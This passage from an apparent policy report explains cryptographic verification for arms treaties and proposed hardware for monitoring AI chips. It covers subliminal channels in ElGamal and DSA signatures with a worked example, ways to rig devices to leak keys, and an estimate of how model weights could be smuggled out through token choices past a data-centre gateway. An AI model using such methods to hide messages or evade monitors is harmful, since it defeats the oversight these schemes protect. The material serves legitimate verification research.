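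The United States would still have created the key e, so it could keep a copy and fabricate the record of a Soviet test. The Soviet Union could also dismiss a genuine record as a fabrication, and no outsider could tell who was right. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposed chaining authentication channels supplied by the host, the monitoring party and perhaps others. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge a message undetectably unless all the parties collude. A party also can't discredit the data alone, for example by publishing its own key.

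| Method | What the host can check before data leave | Could the host forge data? | Could the monitoring party forge data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with one secret key | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Encryption, with the key handed over monthly | Nothing until the handover | No | Yes |
| Plain readings with a shared-key code | The readings but not the code | No | Yes |
| Public-key signature | The readings and the signature | No | Yes, if it kept the signing key |
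| Chained authentication by all parties | The readings and their authentication | Only if all parties collude | Only if all parties collude |

The chained scheme assumes that the sensor gives true readings and that any deception comes from manipulating its data. If somebody has rigged the sensor, every party will authenticate the same false reading.

### Counting missiles in 1,000 silos

The Soviet Union was the host for the seismic stations, but the United States would have been the host under a plan it considered in 1978. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes the plan as a way for the Soviet Union to verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos. The Soviet Union was not supposed to learn which silos held them, because it could have used that information to destroy the missiles in a surprise attack.

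ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the story from one of Simmons's later accounts. Trucks would carry 100 missiles and many dummy loads from silo to silo, so any knowledge of the missiles' locations would soon be out of date. Each silo would contain a sealed unit with sensors, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union sent a query, the unit would answer "missile" or "no missile" and add a cryptographic checksum that the Americans could not forge. More than 100 "missile" answers would reveal a violation.

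According to this account, the experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware. Simmons noticed that the Soviet module might be able to produce several valid checksums for the same answer and pass on information by choosing among them. Ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify any of the 1,000 silos. A module that could hide only two bits in each answer could send the silo's number in five answers.

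The module would also have needed some clue to its position, such as an identity number that Soviet observers could link to a particular silo. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, confirms that an early design for treaty-verification equipment had this weakness and could have revealed a sensor's location.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never built the system. Simmons attributed that decision to the system's cost, not to the flaw he had found.

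Some details of the story are doubtful. Simmons wrote the account that ScienceBlogs used, but he did so about 20 years after the events and partly from notes he no longer understood. He linked the plan to the SALT II treaty's limits, but a reader pointed out that the treaty did not require such a cut in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have been thinking of the later MX missile. The mathematics does not depend on the type of missile, and Simmons had already published it in the 1980s.

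### How a signature hides a message

Simmons called a covert channel of this kind a subliminal channel. His simplest example hides one bit. The device has two secret keys, and the host can use one public key to decode messages encoded with either. The device uses the first secret key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. Either way, the host decodes the correct reading and finds nothing wrong. The intended recipient knows both secret keys, encodes the reading with each and checks which result matches the message.

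In this type of system, hidden messages make forgery easier. Each hidden bit doubles the number of coded messages that the monitoring party will accept for a given reading. If a device with 16 bits of authentication used ten of them to hide a silo number, a forger's chance of guessing an acceptable message would rise from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 64.

Many digital signatures avoid this cost because they include a number that the signer chooses at random. One example is the ElGamal signature, which uses a large prime number p and another public number g. The signer has a secret key u and publishes K = gᵘ mod p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r that has no factor in common with p − 1, and calculates two numbers, x and y:

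x = gʳ mod p
m = ux + ry mod (p − 1)

The second equation gives y, and the pair (x, y) is the signature. Anyone can use K to check it, because a valid signature satisfies:

gᵐ = Kˣ × xʸ mod p

The check works for any suitable r, so a dishonest signer can use the hidden message as r. A recipient who knows the secret key u then recovers it:

r = (m − ux) / y mod (p − 1)

For example, if p = 23, g = 5 and u = 7, then K = 17. To sign the message 10, the device could choose r = 9 and get the signature (11, 17), or choose r = 13 and get (21, 3). The host would find both signatures valid and learn nothing else, but someone who knew u could work out whether the device had sent 9 or 13. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so a single signature can hide much more data than is needed to give the location of a silo.

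The host cannot solve this by demanding to see r. Anyone who knows r can usually solve the same equation for the secret key u and then forge signatures. The monitoring party therefore has a good reason to keep r secret even when r contains no hidden message.

To use this channel, the recipient must know the signing key and so could forge the sender's signature. This is a drawback for ordinary uses, but it would not have troubled the Soviet Union in the missile plan, because it was building the module and could have kept a copy of the key.

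A device can also hide a short message without sharing its key. Suppose the message is 613, the number of a silo, which is 1001100101 in binary. The device tries one random number after another until x ends in those ten digits. Anderson and colleagues put the average at about a thousand attempts, which is easy for a computer. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 40-bit message would take about a trillion attempts. The host might notice if every signature from one silo ended in the same digits, but the builder could prevent this by scrambling the silo number differently each time.

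Simmons asked whether a signer could send long hidden messages without giving away the signing key. Anderson and colleagues found a partial answer, the Newton channel. For some choices of the prime p, an ElGamal signature can be split into several smaller problems. The signer can let the recipient solve the easy ones while the hard ones still protect the signature from forgery. With a prime published in the American signature standard, the channel would carry somewhat more than 160 hidden bits per signature. But the signer has to give up as many bits of the key as it wants to hide in each signature.

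The standard's own method, the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), blocks the Newton channel by using only one of those smaller problems. However, *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) showed that it leaves other channels open. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits in a signature, up from a couple of bits when he began.

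### Taking away the signer's choice

One remedy makes the host and the device choose the random number together. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* gives a version for DSA:

1. The device chooses a secret number k′ and sends the host gᵏ′ mod p, which commits the device to k′ without revealing it.
2. The host chooses its own number k″ and sends it to the device.
3. The device multiplies the two numbers and uses the product as the random number in its signature.
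4. The host uses k″ and the value from the first step to check that the device did so.

The order matters because a device that saw k″ first could choose k′ to produce whatever product it wanted. If the host picks k″ at random, the device can no longer control the random part of the signature. However, the host cannot later prove this to anyone else, because it could have invented the record of the exchange. The host can also choose k″ to hide its own message in the finished signature. Simmons called this the "Cuckoo's Channel".

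The device has to accept a number from the host before it can sign, which would be a practical problem for a treaty because it gives the host a way to send data into sealed equipment. The host could also prevent a signature by withholding the number.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the host change the messages as they pass. The idea extends Simmons's story of two prisoners who exchange letters through a warden who reads them. Desmedt's "active warden" also alters the parts where the prisoners could hide a message.

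In outline, the station sends a coded number, and the host multiplies it by a random factor before passing it on. The monitoring party replies with random yes-or-no questions that only someone with the station's secret key can answer reliably. The station answers them, and the host adjusts the answers to match the random factor. The monitoring party can still confirm that the message came from the station, but the random factor has erased any choice the station made. A second version also stops the monitoring party from hiding instructions to the station in the questions.

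Desmedt claimed to eliminate the hidden channel "almost completely", and discussed what remained:

- The station can send a deliberately wrong number and make the host stop the exchange. This conveys one bit, but the host can see that it has happened.
- The station can vary the timing of its messages or the form of its radio signal. Mathematics applied to the digits does not prevent this, so the host needs a separate remedy.
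- The builder can choose the public key itself to contain a message, although a key that never changes can hold only a limited amount.

The exchange has to happen live, and it produces no lasting proof that the monitoring party could show to others. Desmedt also described a version that produces permanent signatures, but called it less practical. Either version would be awkward for a remote station with an unreliable link.

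A simpler approach is to use a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. The original public-key system that Adleman and Rivest describe works this way if nobody adds random digits, so a host that finds the signature valid also knows that the signer could not have produced a different one for that message. But the host has to be sure that the method has this property. If the host did not know how the two secret keys in Simmons's system were related, the system would look like one with a single key.

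This would have worked well for the missile plan, because an answer of "missile" or "no missile" leaves little room for a hidden message. A seismic station sends thousands of readings, and their last digits are mostly noise. A rigged device could replace some of that noise with a message and then sign the altered readings correctly. The host could compare them with readings from its own seismometer nearby, but the last digits would differ even if neither instrument had been rigged. Rounding the readings before the device signed them would leave less room for a message, but it would also make the station somewhat less sensitive.

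### The Red Box and redaction

A host may also want to remove sensitive information that the sensors collected legitimately. In the early 2010s the US Office of Nuclear Verification supported a warhead-monitoring device that would allow this, called the Red Box in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014). The box sits between a group of sensors and the host. It verifies that the data came from authentic monitoring equipment, signs them, and sends them to the host. The host reviews the data, removes anything it is not allowed to release, and forwards the rest to the monitoring party. The parties can add or remove sensors as the inspection requires.

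Benz and colleagues combined secret and public keys. Secret-key codes are quick to calculate and suit the short link between a sensor and the box, where both ends belong to the same system. A public-key signature suits the next link because the host can check it but cannot forge it.

Redacting signed data normally makes the signature invalid. A device can avoid this by hashing each reading separately and signing the list of hashes. If the host then removes three of 24 hourly readings but leaves their hashes, the signature on the list remains valid. The monitoring party can verify the other 21 readings and see which three are missing.

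If a missing reading has only a few possible values, the monitoring party could calculate the hash of each one and find the match. To prevent this, the device can add a random number to every reading before hashing it. The monitoring party needs those random numbers to check the readings it does receive, so the numbers have to leave the site. A dishonest device could therefore also hide a message in them.

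The right to redact also lets the host remove evidence of a violation. A valid signature shows that the remaining data are genuine, but the removed data might have mattered more. The 1990 protocol on nuclear tests dealt with a similar problem by letting the monitoring party record how long the host's devices interrupted its signals. An agreement that used a Red Box would need a limit on how much the host could remove and a procedure for challenging gaps at suspicious times.

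### Signed data in international monitoring

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. The organisation preparing for it in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor the ground, oceans and air for explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. The text in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) requires the organisation to carry out its checks "in the least intrusive manner possible". The host country usually operates the station, so its own staff are close to the equipment.

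In 1996, Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. Shared keys are poorly suited to a treaty with well over a hundred members, because every state able to check the data could also forge them. With a public key, every member can check a station's signature without gaining the ability to forge it.

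Engineers first demonstrated signatures on continuous data from seismic stations and from infrasound stations, which record very low-pitched sound in the air. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes the next step, signing data from stations that collect radioactive particles and report by e-mail. The proposed method used an existing internet standard, S/MIME, to attach a signature and a certificate for the public key to each message. Stations in the network now sign their data before sending them to Vienna, where the organisation's data centre can check the signatures.

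Inspectors would collect data differently if the organisation sent a team to the site of a suspected test. A conference poster by Mukhortova compares shared-key codes with digital signatures for authenticating this data. Both methods expose alterations, but a signature also prevents an inspector from later denying that they submitted the data.

The IAEA's newer surveillance cameras similarly sign their images inside a sealed housing, so that plant staff cannot replace the images before they reach the inspectors. The IAEA also uses readings from some instruments owned by a plant's operator. These readings should be signed as close to the sensor as possible, since a signature protects data only from that point on. If the operator changes a reading before it is signed, the signature will make the false reading look more trustworthy.

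### The dispute over secret keys

MacArthur and colleagues ruled out secret keys in the Los Alamos slides. Only two years later, Benz and colleagues described the Red Box, which depends on such keys. Both groups were American specialists who worked on monitoring nuclear weapons.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how inspections would work. In the Los Alamos procedure, both parties stand beside the detector during the measurement, so they can see where the result comes from. When data travel over the host's cables or wait in storage until the next visit, inspectors need something the host cannot copy to tell a genuine reading from a forged one. A secret key meets that need, and the designers can still let both parties inspect the circuits, the software and the signing method.

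The parties then have to agree on who generates the key. If the monitoring party generates it, that party could fabricate data and read messages hidden in the signatures. If the host does, it could forge data showing its own compliance. The device could generate the key itself after both parties had approved the device, but a rigged random number generator might produce keys that its builder could predict. Simmons's chained scheme avoids choosing one trusted party, but it requires more equipment and more keys to protect.

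Storing the signing key in the equipment creates further problems. A tamperproof housing can erase the key when somebody opens it, but then even an honest repair requires a new key. MacArthur and colleagues list among the host's concerns that equipment should hold nothing sensitive when it is not in use. The monitoring party has the same concern about a stored signing key, because a host that extracted it could forge data indefinitely. The key also complicates random selection, because a laboratory that takes one copy apart may learn that copy's key. Every copy therefore needs a different key, and the parties should install or generate the working key only after they have chosen which copy to use.

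Anyone with the public key can check a device's signatures, but this doesn't show whether its secret key is still secret, and nobody has a way to check that. The builder could even design the device to leak the key. Cryptographers have shown how to rig a DSA device so that any two consecutive signatures reveal its entire signing key to the builder but look normal to everyone else.

These questions arise for AI chips in attestation, where a chip signs a report of the firmware it is running. Many signing systems are elliptic-curve versions of DSA and also need a new random number for each signature. If that number is 384 bits long, one report could hide a 256-bit encryption key, such as one protecting a Chinese company's AI model. A manufacturer that had kept a copy of the chip's signing key could recover the hidden encryption key from a report that the Chinese operator had read and approved.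 In an American data centre, a copy of the signing key would let the manufacturer forge reports that China was relying on. A second signature from a Chinese device would make it harder to forge a report later, but the chip would still be the only source of the information that both devices signed.

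## Proposals for AI chip hardware that rival states could trust

The flexHEG proposal puts a separate processor beside an accelerator to check what the accelerator does, instead of relying on its reports about itself. The design appeals to rival states because they might have to trust only a small processor rather than the whole accelerator.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a device with two main parts. A guarantee processor measures what the accelerator does and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips to stop the owner from feeding the processor false measurements or copying its secret keys.

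The quality of the guarantee processor's evidence depends on what it can observe of the accelerator. An existing flexHEG prototype measures power consumption, which is difficult to falsify without physical changes but gives only a rough picture of the computation. A guarantee processor could also read the accelerator's memory. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", which makes all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor. The network card is a promising place for the interlock because it already carries traffic between servers and can come from a different manufacturer.

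A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, so no single guarantee processor can monitor all of it. Petrie and colleagues want the processors to exchange encrypted, authenticated records and combine them into one claim, for example that a model's training used fewer than an agreed number of operations. The monitoring party would learn that the total was below the limit but not the total itself. This would be an information barrier like those for warheads, but it would protect much more complicated data.

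How strong the enclosure must be depends on the agreement. If inspectors visit regularly, an enclosure that shows visible damage when opened may be enough. But if a promise about future use has to hold even after the owner turns against the agreement, the device must disable the accelerator before anyone can get past the enclosure. Sensors could detect breaks in a fine conductive mesh and trigger charged capacitors to send a destructive voltage through the chip. Petrie and colleagues want this mechanism to be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

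The enclosure also has to let air or liquid carry away up to 1,200 watts of heat from an accelerator without giving an attacker a way in. IBM and a company called Private Machines already sell smaller cryptographic devices whose enclosures have the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

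### Verifying and enforcing

In a verification-only agreement, the owner can run anything on the accelerator and uses the guarantee processor to prove what it ran. If the owner breaks a rule or stops supplying proof, the other states have to respond by ordinary means such as sanctions. A device that enforces the rules blocks forbidden computations from running. It might apply one fixed set of rules to everyone or let certain governments decide which users' chips to restrict or shut down.

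Petrie and colleagues argue that verification-only devices would give states no coercive power they did not already have. That is true of the functions the parties agree on, but some hardware could do more than they agreed to. Unlike a power meter beside an accelerator, an interlock can stop the accelerator because it controls the only path for data, and only its firmware can limit it to monitoring. A host that fears remote shutdown therefore has reason to prefer a device that physically cannot block anything, even if that device provides weaker evidence.

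*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes furthest towards enforcement. It proposes spreading many small security blocks across the accelerator, each of which checks for a valid licence. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them to use the chip without permission. The blocks need no separate guarantee processor, but whoever issues the licences can stop the chip by withholding them.

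### Three ways to agree on a design

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes three ways to arrive at a device that rival states might accept. The states could scrutinise an existing design, create a new one together, or have each bloc supply its own version of the same part.

Examining an existing design looks fastest, because companies already make security processors. But they design them for customers who face weaker adversaries than a rival state, are under pressure to release them quickly, and often integrate them closely with proprietary circuits. An open-source design avoids the secrecy of proprietary circuits, but it may still contain a weakness that looks like an ordinary engineering choice. The study mentions Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in an American encryption standard. Many cryptographers suspect that the NSA deliberately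 weakened the generator.

If the states design the part together, each has to justify its choices to the other's engineers, which makes such a weakness harder to slip in. According to the study, joint design is most useful for the enclosure, because mathematical proof can establish much about a processor's logic but far less about whether a mesh and sensors will stop a skilled attacker. The difficulty is political, since the engineers would have to meet for years, and the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended with the crisis of 1999.

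Separate supply requires less cooperation. In one variant, each bloc builds the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, so it has a strong incentive to make them hard to break. The study rejects this arrangement for guarantee processors because the supplier could leave a flaw that would let it restrict the other bloc's chips. It suggests instead that every device contain one guarantee processor from each bloc.

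### When two processors disagree

Suppose an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led bloc each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. A device containing both would work roughly like this:

1. Both processors receive the same measurements from the accelerator.
2. Each applies the agreed rules and produces an answer.
3. A comparison circuit releases the answer only if the two are identical.
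4. If they differ, the device locks.

Neither bloc can now issue a false statement of compliance alone. Hidden messages also become harder to send, because an answer with anything added would not match the other processor's. This works only if there is one correct answer. If each processor generated its own random number for a signature, two uncompromised processors would produce different signatures every time, so they would need a signature method without random numbers or a random number they had generated together.

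However, either bloc can stop the accelerator by making its processor give a wrong answer. The mismatch doesn't show which processor is at fault, and the guilty bloc could blame a bug. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that using several makers may increase the risk of sabotage by one compromised processor. They also suggest using three processors and deciding by vote.

| Arrangement | Who could falsify an answer | Who could stop the chip |
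|---|---|---|
| One processor | Its maker | Its maker |
| Two processors that must match | Only both makers together | Either maker |
| Three processors, majority vote | Any two makers together | Any two makers together |

With two rival blocs, the third maker would hold the deciding vote, and each bloc would have to believe that the other did not control it. A verification-only agreement allows a simpler solution. When the answers differ, the device could withhold the certificate of compliance but let the accelerator keep running. Sabotage would then only leave the owner unable to prove compliance for a while.

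The device still needs an enclosure that both blocs trust, because an owner who could reach the comparison circuit might disconnect the rival's processor and feed in its own processor's answer twice. The study suggests putting one enclosure inside another, each from a different bloc. The comparison circuit could be simple enough for both blocs to examine completely. Duplicating the security parts might raise their cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost, which the study considers acceptable under an agreement.

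Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, showed that a related idea works in practice. They built a circuit board with 120 commercial security chips that jointly generate keys, decrypt messages and sign them. Each chip in a group holds only a share of the secret key, so the complete key never exists in one place. When the group creates a key, every chip commits to its contribution before seeing the others. The key stays secret as long as one chip in the group is honest. If each of k suppliers has the same independent chance e of being compromised, the chance that the key is safe is:

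P(safe) = 1 − eᵏ

If each of three suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is not is 99.9 per cent. But when signing requires every share of the key, any chip that withholds its share can block it, and the chance that at least one of the three is compromised is 27 per cent. The designers included a way to pass a key to a second group of chips, which could serve as a spare. In an AI agreement, splitting the key would mean that neither the chip's maker nor either government held a copy that could be used to forge reports. It would not let the signing chips check whether the measurements they received were true.

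### Watching the factory

An approved design is of little use if the factory makes something else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes continuous oversight of the places that make guarantee processors, either by an international body or by the main member states. The measures include:

- locks on manufacturing equipment, so that a representative of the international body has to authorise any change to a different chip design
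- automated tests of every processor by someone other than its manufacturer
- random assignment of finished processors to different testing sites
- cameras and resident observers, for example one from each major bloc on duty at all times
- access controls, and background checks on staff for links to intelligence agencies
- tamper-evident packaging for shipments between sites

The parties would also examine a random sample of finished devices in depth. The oversight procedures would be public, since the main suspects are the participating governments, which would know them anyway. Intelligence agencies and other teams would be invited to attack the production process and rewarded if they succeeded.

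Each measure covers a weakness in another. A factory could not send an altered batch to a friendly testing site, nor could a corrupt site choose which batches it received. The inspectors who lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk are a partial precedent for resident observers, but they watched what came out of the gate, while these observers would work inside a factory full of commercial secrets. Petrie and colleagues suggest making key parts separately from other products, which would make the observers easier to accept but require dedicated production lines.

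In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways of checking chip production and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. They recommend combining several and concentrating the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral organisations could do the checking, so companies would not have to show their data to a rival state. Concentrating the strictest checks fits the flexHEG plan, which needs them for only one small type of chip.

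### How small the trusted part can be

Accelerators are too complex, and their designs too secret, for engineers to examine them as they would a simple radiation detector. Petrie and Aarne argue that engineers could examine a guarantee processor instead of the whole accelerator. This processor can be smaller and simpler, it does not have to be fast enough to compete in the market, and its maker can publish the design without revealing trade secrets.

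The processor's size depends on what it has to do. The blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* only check licences and count down an allowance of use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, about 11 times as many as the 6502 processor in the Princeton radiation detector, and 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of a chip's area. Examiners could study one block thoroughly, but they would still have to confirm that the other copies matched it and that the accelerator could not work without them.

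A guarantee processor that checks the accelerator's arithmetic would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so one unit's proportional share would be about a billion. This crude estimate suggests that such a processor would itself be too complex to examine physically in full.

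Even a perfect guarantee processor depends on the chip around it. If it reads the accelerator's memory through a plug-in slot, its requests pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake the replies. If it uses the accelerator's own counters, it depends on the chip it is supposed to check. The interlock best addresses this problem because it observes the traffic directly and can treat the accelerator as a black box, though it still has to infer what happened inside the accelerator from its inputs and outputs.

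The small-part argument helps a monitoring party that wants to know how a host is using its accelerators. It does less to reassure a Chinese host worried that an American accelerator contains a hidden off-switch, because the switch would be in the part that nobody had examined. An interlock could block suspicious commands from outside, but ordinary-looking data or a preset date could also trigger the switch.

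### Monitoring from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues divide the possible evidence into six layers. Each layer, if fully implemented, is meant to be enough to verify an agreement by itself, so that the others still work if one fails.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records from the AI chip | The monitoring party may distrust the chip's designer or factory |
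| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and other physical signals | The analysts have to infer the computation, probably on a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | A violation may need few accomplices, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff who answer questions | Some people lie well |
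| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The on-chip layer gives the clearest view of the computation but is the hardest to secure. Baker and colleagues recommend dedicated, open security circuits that outside experts have tried to break, with cameras around the chips to reveal physical tampering. A serious flaw in the silicon may be fixable only by replacing the chips. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre accelerators in 2023, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. Companies find such flaws regularly. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and verifying firmware.

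Taps and sensors avoid this difficulty because they are separate devices, so they can be slow and simple without impairing the accelerator. The monitoring party can also obtain them from suppliers it trusts. It would then rely on its own hardware for evidence about a chip it did not design and cannot inspect, as the American teams relied on their own CORRTEX recorders. The host would scan each device and limit what it could transmit, usually by keeping it off the internet.

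The analysis needs powerful computers, which nobody can examine as thoroughly as a sensor. Baker and colleagues therefore propose dividing control of the building. The monitoring party supplies, guards and operates the computers, while the host controls everything that leaves the room, including signals sent by cable or radio and anything people carry out. The host can then load its models and data into the computers and let out only a short verdict. This avoids the contest over who handles the equipment last, because the monitoring party never has to give up its computers. The host takes the greater risk, since it puts its most valuable secrets into a rival's machines and depends entirely on its control over what leaves the room to protect them.

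Neither party has tested this arrangement against the other, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether off-chip methods can cover every case.

### A gateway without a shared processor

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed recent design. It puts a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, to stop the host from secretly sending out the results of undeclared computations. The parties do not have to agree on a processor to trust.

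1. The host's device and the monitoring party's device each commit to a random number, reveal it, and combine the two.
2. The gateway writes these joint random numbers into parts of each data packet where the host could have hidden a message. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. A processor on the monitoring party's side calculates hashes of the packets' contents and sends it only the hashes.
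4. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the host a copy of this signal so that it can confirm nothing else has left.
5. Later the monitoring party picks some of the hashes, and the host has to supply the matching data to a secure facility that re-runs the declared computation.

In the second step, the gateway acts as Desmedt's active warden. In Desmedt's case the host was the warden, but here the host is the suspected smuggler, so the monitoring party needs to watch the gateway too, which it can do with further splitters. A splitter has no software or transistors, so it is much better suited to joint examination than any chip.

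The largest remaining gap is in the AI's answers. Small rounding differences mean that re-running a model does not always reproduce exactly the same text, so the checkers have to tolerate slight deviations. A host could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. For a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that amounts to:

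0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in about 2.3 days. This is the worst case, in which the whole cluster is answering customers at full capacity and the host controls every answer. Software that gives exactly the same result every time would prevent this, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 release from the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that such software is practical at scale. By comparison, faking hardware failures at the normal rate would let the host send only about a thousand bits a day.

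Nobody has yet built the gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers, however, have built similar packet-cleaning devices that run at full speed. The paper estimates that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The gateway would also require physical monitoring of the entire site, because a host could bypass it with a hidden cable or a drive carried in a briefcase.

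### Open designs and machine-checked proofs

Some parts for a guarantee processor already exist. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the small circuit that verifies a device's firmware at startup. Google launched OpenTitan with several partners in 2019, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia created Caliptra. Petrie and colleagues recommend building on designs like these, which engineers in any country can study.

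The best-known model for the software is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its code, about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. The project took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program for some processors. This removes the need to trust the compiler, a problem the British and Norwegian team faced with their Ada code.

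Proofs of this kind are particularly useful between rivals because a state can check its adversary's proof with its own proof checker, which is a much smaller program than the tools that produced the proof. It could check a proof written by an AI model in the same way, so AI could do much of the labour without either side having to trust the other's model. The two states would still have to agree on the specification and confirm that the chip ran the code they had verified.

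There is not yet good evidence on how much money this would save. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and Alam (2026) surveyed the use of AI in checking hardware and tried it on an open Nvidia accelerator design. They report that AI can significantly speed up tasks such as identifying threats and planning tests, but they insist on confirming its output by simulation and formal proof. No known published comparison from 2026 shows what AI-written proofs cost for firmware. The case study also used a public design, whereas secrecy would keep a rival's engineers and their AI tools from examining most commercial accelerators.

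Enclosures for whole accelerators are at an earlier stage. The start-up TamperSec is developing one meant to detect attempts to modify the chip inside, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body, commissioned the flexHEG study. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a larger public programme with open results. But by late 2026 no government was known to have proposed jointly trusted chip hardware to a rival.

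### How long it would take

Estimates of the time required vary partly because they stop at different points.

| Source | What would be ready | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | One version of flexHEG, designed and tested for fitting to existing chips | Less than 2 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Accelerators with built-in flexHEG, after they have displaced older chips in frontier AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
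| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | On-chip counting of operations, in sufficiently wide use | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless at the frontier. If manufacturers had begun in December 2026, both steps would have been due to finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The flexHEG study expressed hope for large-scale deployment by 2027. Petrie and Aarne's estimates cover only engineering and the replacement of old chips, so negotiations and a rival's examination of the design would take additional time.

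*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. It argues for hardware that reveals tampering, backed by inspections, because no device is likely to resist a determined state forever. This would lower the demands on the enclosure, but states would have to let inspectors into data centres.

Inspectors' physical access to chips can replace some of the missing technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, under which inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips. The treaty would ban clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Meanwhile, the parties would develop tamper-resistant chip features, and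 as these improved, owners could use more of their chips with fewer inspections.

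## Applying these procedures to jointly governed firmware

The chip features that could one day replace inspectors run on firmware, which changes far more often than the monitoring instruments used under past treaties did. If the United States and China governed that firmware jointly, both would have to approve every release. The easiest case is a release for a guarantee processor, the small chip that would check an accelerator under the flexHEG proposal, because its source code could be public. Suppose a new release changes how this processor counts operations, and American-designed accelerators in a Chinese data centre will depend on that release.

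### Specification and source review

Engineers from both states would first agree in writing on what the new code must do, as Britain and Norway did for their warhead detector. A detector's specification mostly describes a measurement, but the firmware's would also have to list what the code must never do, such as stop the accelerator for a reason outside the rules, send out anything beyond the agreed record, or accept an unapproved update. An attacker could exploit anything missing from that list, because reviewers would have nothing to check the code against.

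Both sides would then read the source code. The American laboratories wanted the same access to the software of the Mayak detector. Russia was to write that software, so only the Americans, as the monitoring party, needed access. With jointly governed firmware, each state would be the host at some sites and the monitoring party at others, so its reviewers would search the same code both for ways to falsify reports and for ways to spy or shut chips down.

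After the first release, reviewers would mostly read the changes. This saves time, but a patient author can spread a hidden function over several releases that each look harmless. In 2024, a contributor called Jia Tan added a back door to XZ Utils, a compression program used in most versions of Linux, after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by chance after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

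### Two builds, one file

Part of the XZ back door was in the files that Jia Tan packaged for release but not in the public source repository. Someone who read only the repository would have missed that part, and building from the repository alone would have produced a different program.

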